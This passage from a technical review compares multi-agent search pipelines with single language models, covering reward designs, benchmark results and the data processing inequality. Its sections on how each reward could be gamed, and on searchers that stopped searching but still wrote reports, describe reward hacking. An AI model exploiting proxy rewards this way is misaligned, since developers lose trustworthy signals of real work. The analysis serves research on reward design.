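The M-ASK paper reports an average F1 of 50.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, but Park and colleagues' reproduction with the same model scored 35.1%. Most of the difference arises because the reproduction's figure is exact match and the two averages cover different question sets. The M-ASK paper includes AmbigQA, M-ASK's best set at 68.3%, while the reproduction uses TriviaQA instead. On the six sets that both papers use, M-ASK averages 47.1% F1 in its own paper. In the reproduction, it averages 30.9% on exact match but 44.2% under an AI judge that accepts different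 wording. M-ASK trains on F1, which puts less pressure on it to match the reference word for word. DAC still leads M-ASK under the judge, by 52.7% to 48.6% over all seven sets, but by less than on exact match.

### A teacher for the searcher's report

*MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the searcher its own training signal. The searcher reads the retrieved passages and writes a report. The answerer sees the report instead of the passages, so the searcher can lose a fact in the same way as the lighthouse summariser.

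Training has two stages, both using Qwen3-4B. The first trains a plain chain of searcher and answerer. Nine-tenths of the searcher's reward depends on the final answer, and one-tenth is a bonus for searching. The searcher gets the full bonus after two searches and half of it after one. Any output with an invalid action format receives −1. Sun and colleagues then freeze the trained chain and use it as the *teacher*.

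In the second stage, an untrained copy of the model plays a larger team. A leader splits the question into subtasks, sends out searchers, and chooses which of their reports go to the answerer. The leader and the answerer learn mainly from final answers. For each token that a searcher writes, the teacher reads the same subtask, passages and preceding text, and the program compares the two models' probabilities for that token:

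advantage = 0.01 × log( *P*<sub>teacher</sub> / *P*<sub>student</sub> ).

If the searcher had a 20% chance of writing "Graz" at a given point in its report and the teacher would have had a 60% chance, the advantage is 0.01 × log 3, or about +0.011, and training makes "Graz" more likely. If the searcher had a 40% chance of writing "harbour" and the teacher would have had a 10% chance, the advantage is about −0.014, and training makes "harbour" less likely. Every token gets such a signal, even when all the runs on a question end in a wrong answer and an outcome reward would give the searcher nothing to learn from.

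The table gives exact match averaged over seven question sets, with four attempts per question.

| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Searcher and answerer, untrained | 25.09% |
| Searcher and answerer, trained (the teacher) | 36.07% |
| Leader's team, untrained | 28.60% |
| Leader's team, searchers rewarded mainly by an AI judge | 34.62% |
| Leader's team, searchers rewarded for the final answer only | 17.78% |
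| Leader's team, untrained model as the teacher | 29.50% |
| Leader's team, trained teacher (the final system) | 38.68% |

When only the final answer was rewarded, the searchers stopped searching between training steps 300 and 400. They made no searches in 20,000 test runs, yet 99.5% of the runs contained reports. Between the same two steps, the share of runs that reached a final answer rose from half to nearly all, so skipping the search may have been the easiest way to finish. Giving each role its own baseline did not prevent this, although it had kept an earlier search pipeline from abandoning its searcher. The searchers had no bonus for searching, so the result does not show that every outcome-based reward would fail.

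The AI judge was a copy of the 4-billion-parameter model in training. It was given the question, the subtask and the report, but not the passages, so it could not detect that a report had left out Graz. A stronger judge with access to the passages might do much better.

Part of the final system's 4.06-point lead over the judged team also comes from unfinished or malformed answers, which made up 3.73% of the judged team's runs and 0.68% of the final system's. If the judged team had answered those questions at its usual accuracy, it would have gained about 1.3 points. The final system leads the trained chain by 2.61 points but reads about 2.4 times as much text.

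In one example, the question was which body of water lies near the place where the band Athlete formed. The untrained leader asked whether there was a place called Athlete in Florida. A searcher truthfully reported that there was none, and the answerer replied that no body of water was involved. The trained team answered correctly in all four attempts. Sun and colleagues chose this case because the other two systems they show had failed it every time, so it illustrates the change but not how common it is.

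### Penalties for broken formats

Developers also have to decide how to reward malformed outputs during training. SIGHT rewards answers and evidence only if the format is valid. *ClueWeaver* (2026), which trains an evidence finder and an interpreter on long stories, gives a small base reward for valid format and adds the rest for correct content. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), a search agent loses reward for each format violation and each repeated search. If it answers before recording any facts, it gets no reward for the final answer, even if the answer is right.

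When training compares runs with each other, as GRPO does, a penalty of −1 for malformed messages can reinforce bad messages just because they parse. Suppose five runs all end in a wrong answer, and one of them is also malformed. If the others each score 0, the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the malformed run gets an advantage of −2 and the other four each get +0.5. This should do little harm early on, when a role has to learn the format anyway, but it could slow learning later.

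In Sun and colleagues' chain, the share of runs without a usable final answer fell from 3.41% to 0.10% during training. They did not train a version without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Park and colleagues trained Search-R1 with and without an added format reward, using both PPO and GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the format reward lowered average exact match by about 2 points under either method. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the average by 2.2 points under PPO and 0.7 under GRPO. A format reward can therefore lower accuracy, and a developer who can use constrained decoding may not need one.

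### Rewarding answers that stay within the evidence

An answer can match the reference and still contain claims that the evidence does not support. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, penalise such answers with a signal from inside the model. Their pipeline has a query planner, an evidence selector and an answerer, which all receive the reward

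*R* = F1 − 0.08 *H*,

where *H* is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the risk that the answer is false. To get *H*, a program measures the size of the outputs of certain *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, as the model processes the answer. A small network called the critic turns these measurements into a risk score. The critic learned from pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions. Given a true answer and a false one that it had not seen, it rates the false one as riskier about 76% of the time.

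On RAGTruth, a benchmark for unsupported claims, GPT-4o-mini detected such claims in 21.2% of the pipeline's answers when Qwen3-8B played the roles, compared with 32.0% for MMOA-RAG, the strongest rival. With Llama2-13B, the rates were 27.7% and 31.0%.

In one control, Jia and colleagues kept the same penalties but shuffled them among the answers, so that a penalty no longer matched the answer that had caused it. On RAGTruth, F1 was 44.4% with no critic, 46.2% with shuffled penalties and 47.9% with the real ones. About half of the gain in F1 therefore did not depend on matching penalties to answers, which weakens the explanation for the gains in answer quality. The gain in recall did depend on the matching, since recall fell from 43.8% with no critic to 38.2% with shuffled penalties and rose to 48.1% with real ones.

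The critic can also penalise an answerer for admitting that evidence is missing. In one case, the question was why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia had died. None of the selected passages gave a cause, so the answerer wrote "not mentioned". The reference answer was "stroke", and the critic assigned a high risk score. Under DAC's rules, the same reply would have earned a reward of 1. ClueWeaver also penalises phrases such as "cannot determine" when it judges them unsupported. A developer who wants a missing fact to trigger another search should avoid a reward that treats every such admission as an error.

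*Search-G1* (2026) tests more directly whether the model relies on evidence. It checks whether the model could have answered without any documents and whether deleting the evidence would change its result. The model earns credit for relying on evidence only when it could not have answered alone, and it earns credit for answering directly when it could. Running both tests on every attempt would take a lot of computation, so small predictors estimate the test results from the model's internal activations.

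### How each reward could be gamed

A developer wants the next role to be able to work out the answer from the message, and all of these rewards are proxies for that. Training will favour any easier way of earning the same reward.

| Reward | What it measures | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| String check (SIGHT, DAC) | Whether the reference answer appears in the text | A summariser lists every city in the passages |
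| DAC's searcher reward | The string check, and whether the answerer accepts the evidence | If the answerer stops abstaining, only the string check is left |
| M-ASK's turn reward | Change in the temporary answer's F1 | A search that confirms a correct guess earns nothing |
| Teacher's score | Similarity to what the teacher would write | The searcher copies the teacher's omissions |
| AI judge without the passages | Whether a report looks adequate | A fluent invention passes |
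| Bonus for searching | The number of searches | A pointless second query earns the bonus |
| Attention penalty | Resemblance to answers the critic learned to treat as true | A confident guess scores better than an honest refusal |

The string check is easiest to exploit when the answer is short. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and a plain search for the letters "no" succeeds in almost any English passage. The check is also easier for a summariser to exploit than for a searcher. DAC's searcher can only choose queries, and the search engine returns at most three passages for each, but a summariser writes its own text and can fill it with candidate answers. A length limit or a penalty for extra names would make that harder.

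M-ASK's reward has a different weakness. If the planner already has "Graz" from memory, the first answer scores 1 and no later search can raise that score. A search that finds passage 5 earns 0, and one that confuses the answerer earns −1, so the planner's best choice is to stop immediately. The answer is right, but a later role that has to cite a source would have no evidence to cite.

The teacher's omissions are harder to detect. Sun and colleagues trained the teacher on final answers, and the answerer's prompt told it to use its own knowledge as well as the reports. A report that omitted a fact the answerer already knew would still have earned full reward. The teacher may therefore have learned to leave out well-known facts, and its token scores would pass that habit on to the larger team's searchers.

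## When does one model do better than a pipeline?

Better prompts, checks and training can reduce what a pipeline loses at its handoffs, but one model that keeps its whole context has no handoffs. A pipeline is therefore worth using only if it gains something elsewhere. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that pipelines usually have no such gain on multi-hop questions when both systems are allowed the same amount of reasoning.

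### Why a message cannot hold more than its source

Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single model would have in its context, including its earlier reasoning, and *M* the message that a role writes after reading *C*. The role has no other access to *Y*, so anything *M* reveals about *Y* must come through *C*. Probability theory calls this a *Markov chain*:

*Y* ↔ *C* ↔ *M*.

The *data processing inequality* then gives

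*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), or equivalently *H*(*Y* | *M*) ≥ *H*(*Y* | *C*).

The message can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. For example, if the passages don't show whether Varga studied in Graz or Vienna, a summary of them can't show it either.

Tran and Kiela then move from information to errors. Let *P*<sub>e</sub>(*X*) be the lowest error rate that any method can reach when it has only *X*, and take the best method for answering from the message. Anyone who holds *C* can imitate it by writing a message with the same probabilities as the summariser and then applying the method to that message. The imitation makes exactly as many errors as the pipeline. It is only one of the methods open to someone with the full context, so the best of them does at least as well:

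*P*<sub>e</sub>(*C*) ≤ *P*<sub>e</sub>(*M*).

This comparison assumes ideal readers, but a real model may overlook things in a long or noisy context. Tran and Kiela write *C̃*<sub>α</sub> for the context as the model effectively uses it, where a larger α means more damage. Under the inequality, *M* carries no more information than *C*, but a good summary can still carry more than *C̃*<sub>α</sub>.

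Suppose a model that reads fifty passages at once overlooks the sentence about Graz 30% of the time. A summariser that reads five passages at a time overlooks it 5% of the time, and the answerer misreads the short summary 2% of the time. The pipeline gets the fact into the answer in 93% of runs (0.95 × 0.98), compared with 70% for the single model. A single model can get some of this benefit by writing notes before answering, and it can still check them against the passages.

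The proof also leaves out computation. Extra reasoning adds no information about *Y*, but it helps a real model use the information it has. A pipeline of five calls usually reasons for longer than one call, so a fair test has to control for the amount of reasoning.

### Tests with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela capped each system's *thinking tokens*, the tokens it uses for intermediate reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. They tested four models from 2025 (Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on MuSiQue's four-hop questions and on FRAMES, another multi-hop set. None of the systems used tools.

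In the sequential pipeline, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers take the steps in turn with equal shares of the budget, and an aggregator writes the answer. Four other designs run roles in parallel. The most consistent was debate, in which two roles answer and criticise each other's answers, and an aggregator writes the final one. The table gives accuracy as scored by an AI judge, averaged over the four models and two question sets.

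| Thinking tokens allowed | One model | Sequential pipeline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the sequential pipeline scores 3.3 points lower than a single model on average, while debate nearly matches the single model at the largest budgets. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token results because such a small budget produces no useful reasoning. Gemini also follows a requested budget only loosely, and several calls produce more reasoning than one call under the same cap. That probably explains much of why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% alone on FRAMES and 65.4% in the pipeline.

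The caps limited token use but did not equalise it. With a 1,000-token cap on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens per question when working alone and 530 in the pipeline. It still did better alone, scoring 33.1% compared with 28.7% in the pipeline.

Of the 1,175 questions in that comparison, 124 were answered correctly only by the single model and 72 only by the pipeline. In 101 of the 124, the right answer never appeared in the pipeline's reasoning. In the other 23, the pipeline wrote the right answer but left it out of its final output. Across the 124 questions, the pipeline considered about ten entities per question, compared with about six for the single model, whose reasoning stayed closer to the question's wording. The pipeline probably failed mainly because its steps drifted away from the question, and less often because it dropped an answer it had found.

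Tran and Kiela tested the effect of a damaged context by corrupting the text before Qwen3-30B read it, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single model did better than the pipeline. At 70%, the pipeline did better, most clearly with random replacements. When they deleted tokens, the pipeline never got clearly ahead, and when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single model stayed ahead throughout.

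Both systems worked from the same damaged text, so the pipeline must have won by using it better. But it won when the text was mostly random tokens, which is rare in real documents. Search engines often return irrelevant sentences, but those were not enough to put the pipeline ahead.

### More agents, more samples or more thinking

Thinking tokens are only one resource. Five roles that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls, and a comparison with one call also rewards the team for its extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates three ways to spend computation. A system can draw independent answers and take a vote (more samples), extend one chain of work (more thinking), or let one chain read another's output (more agents). If *f*(*B*) is the best accuracy that any method without such communication reaches on budget *B*, then

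*p*<sub>team</sub> − *p*<sub>one</sub> = [ *p*<sub>team</sub> − *f*(*B*) ] + [ *f*(*B*) − *p*<sub>one</sub> ].

The gain from using several roles instead of a single answer combines the effect of coordination with what the extra computation would have achieved anyway. In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a five-role debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time. Those answers were the debate's own opening round, so voting on them took less computation and was more accurate than continuing the debate.

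Nobody can measure *f*(*B*) exactly, so PACE uses a rule with two directions. To credit coordination with a gain, the rival baseline must have used at least as much of the resource in question. To rule out a gain, it is enough to find a baseline that used no more and did as well. For a debate with *K* roles and *T* rounds in which each role reads the others' latest replies, the number of independent samples that costs the same number of tokens is

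*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) *K* (*K* − 1) *r*,

where *r* is the reply's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. With five roles, three rounds and *r* = 0.25, a fair vote needs 25 samples.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this to nine published studies. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared when the single model was sampled repeatedly. Teams averaged 4.2 points below baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget. These figures aren't an estimate for the whole literature, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The trained generator and evaluator described earlier also lost most of their lead when a single model got more attempts or a longer response.

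The audit also supports a narrower reading of Tran and Kiela's results. Averaged over the sequential pipeline and debate at all six budgets, teams trailed a single model by only 0.7 points, and without the sequential pipeline they led by 0.2. The single model's advantage in those data is therefore mostly over sequential pipelines. PACE counts such a pipeline as more thinking, because each call reads only the pipeline's own earlier output. That makes sense if the pipeline passes on everything. If a summariser withholds the passages from the answerer, this classification overlooks the loss of information that matters in a pipeline.

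### Ten benchmarks under the same step limits

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with six well-known multi-role designs, all using GPT-4.1, on 3,302 tasks in reasoning, coding, instruction following and retrieval. They matched the tools and the number of steps in each agent run, but the number of runs depended on the design, so token use varied widely.

| System | Accuracy, mean of three runs | Tokens per task |
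|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

EvoAgent, the only design that outscored the single agent, writes several variants of an agent's prompt for each task, has each variant answer separately, and merges five of the answers. This is close to drawing more samples from the single agent, and Fu and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote over repeated runs of that agent. About two-thirds of EvoAgent's gain comes from one of the ten benchmarks, a set of reasoning puzzles. The three designs that used the fewest tokens used far fewer than the single agent, so their low scores don't show how they would do with the same number of tokens.

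The ranking depends on the task and the model. In Jarvis, the closest of the six to a pipeline, a controller plans subtasks, hands them to executors and writes up the results. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that need search and file reading, Jarvis with GPT-4.1 scored 46.7% in a single run and used fewer tokens than the single agent, which scored 37.6%. With Qwen3-32B, Jarvis scored 26.1% and the single agent 30.9%.

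Fu and colleagues also checked whether correct first answers were still correct at the end. In one ChatEval run on GSM8K, the first expert role gave a usable number on 371 problems and was right on 350. The final answer was wrong on 36 of those 350 problems, and right on only 6 of the 21 that the first role got wrong. One problem was to find how many pieces of fruit remained from 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges after someone had eaten two. The first role correctly answered 12 and later roles agreed, but the system's final output was 10.

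A workflow can also lose part of the question. One GAIA task gave clues to a television show, a restaurant and a book, and the book had to meet a condition involving two award winners. EvoAgent followed the clues but dropped the condition, and its answer was wrong. A team with planner, solver, verifier and writer roles, built in the coding tool Claude Code with GPT-4.1 as its model, kept the condition with the subtask about the book. Its roles exchanged candidates and evidence, and a verifier checked the result before the writer produced the right answer.

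Fu and colleagues picked this single task as an illustration. The Claude Code team also solved 66.7% of GAIA overall, but it ran with different software and limits, so its roles may not explain the result. The example still shows that a sequence of roles can preserve a condition if each handoff states it explicitly.

### Error growth and sequential tasks

A single model is best suited to tasks in which each step depends on the last. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google and MIT, tested this at a larger scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared one agent with four team designs, using nine models and six benchmarks and matching the total number of steps. In the *independent* design, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator, the members of a *decentralised* team all message each other, and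 a *hybrid* team has both features. None is a plain sequential pipeline, though the centralised design comes close. The table leaves out the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks.

| Task | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
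| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the planning tasks, every team design scored between 39% and 70% lower than the single agent. To craft a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent had a necessary job. By contrast, financial analysis is naturally divisible because agents can study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately.

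In the study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised ones 7.8 times, hybrid ones 5.1 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in execution traces, and not the increase in wrong answers. On average, the single agent solved 46.6% of tasks and independent agents solved 37.0%, so the failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high for independent agents (63.0% against 53.4%). After controlling for other measures such as efficiency, the researchers found no detectable effect of the trace-based factor on scores. The ordering of the factors does suggest that a role that checks outputs before combining them limits the spread of errors, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

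Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once one agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The threshold is the ratio of two fitted numbers, 0.040 and 0.236, converted back into a success rate. The uncertainty interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so I would treat 45% as very approximate. The rule fits their own command-line tasks poorly, since the single agent solved only 34.4% of them and the centralised team solved 27.8%. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

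Two papers from October 2026 challenge the rule from opposite sides. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) covers agents that deal with customers under a written policy. The single agent was the better choice at every level of capability, even where the rule predicts a gain from teamwork. A customer supplies information turn by turn, so an orchestrator can't divide the work in advance. But only two of the conditions were clearly below 45%, and the orchestrator planned without seeing the tools' schemas. Swapping the model that played the customer also turned one tie into a ten-point win for the team.

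*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that performance on search tasks keeps improving up to 128 agents. Its agents publish findings to a shared store and don't wait for each other to finish assigned jobs. The paper attributes the poor returns in earlier studies to agents reading unlimited amounts of each other's output. If that is right, part of the effect Kim and colleagues measured came from how the agents shared messages.

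### When splitting the work is justified

The case for a single model is weaker when the documents don't fit in one context window, because a lone agent then also has to work from summaries. Suppose the text is ten windows long and each summary keeps a given fact 95% of the time. A fact from the first window passes through nine summaries before the agent answers, so it survives 63% of the time if the losses are independent. If ten readers each take one window and report directly to an answerer, every fact passes through only one summary. However, a reader may not recognise a fact whose importance depends on another reader's window, as with the passage about Varga's studies. Asking the readers a second round of questions after their first reports would help.

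Parallel search is worthwhile when the searches don't depend on each other, as in the financial analysis above and in Anthropic's research system. Even if accuracy stays the same, the user waits only for the slowest branch. Parallel search doesn't help with the lighthouse question because the search for Varga's place of study can't begin until another search has found Varga's name.

Sometimes no role is allowed to read everything. Davidson and colleagues expect future systems to combine agents from different developers, each with its own information, privileges and tools. A hospital's agent may hold patient records that an insurer's agent is not allowed to open. The data processing inequality still holds, but no single model can be given the full context, so keeping the information separate means accepting the loss of information between roles.

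One model can do much better than several when the information needed for a task would be split among them. In PACE's own test, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the same four clues, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six extra clues that favoured the right one. One call with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five copies in debate were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. All five copies mentioned both of their extra clues in only 6% of cases.

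Splitting information between two copies of a model hurts stronger models less. In *The Collaboration Tax* (a separate study from the one on weakened warnings), Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 32 tasks that one model could solve with all the information, then split the information between two copies. The weakest models lost roughly half of their score, and the strongest lost less but still did worse than alone. In failed conversations, the copies often stated facts that neither had been given, didn't ask each other for missing ones, didn't combine their information, or accepted an answer without reworking it. Adding an instruction against each of these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss, so a developer who has to split information should at least tell roles to ask for what they lack.

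Lower cost justifies using a cheap model for bulk reading. Suppose a question requires reading 500,000 tokens of documents, and a strong model charges $5 per million input tokens while a cheap one charges $0.25. The strong model alone would cost $2.50. If the cheap model reads everything and passes on a 5,000-token summary, the reading costs about 15 cents. Even if the strong model reopened all the documents for half of the questions, the average cost would be $1.40 per question. The cheap model still has to be good at reading, since He and colleagues found that a better summariser usually raised accuracy more than a better answerer. The strong model also needs some way to tell when to reopen the documents.
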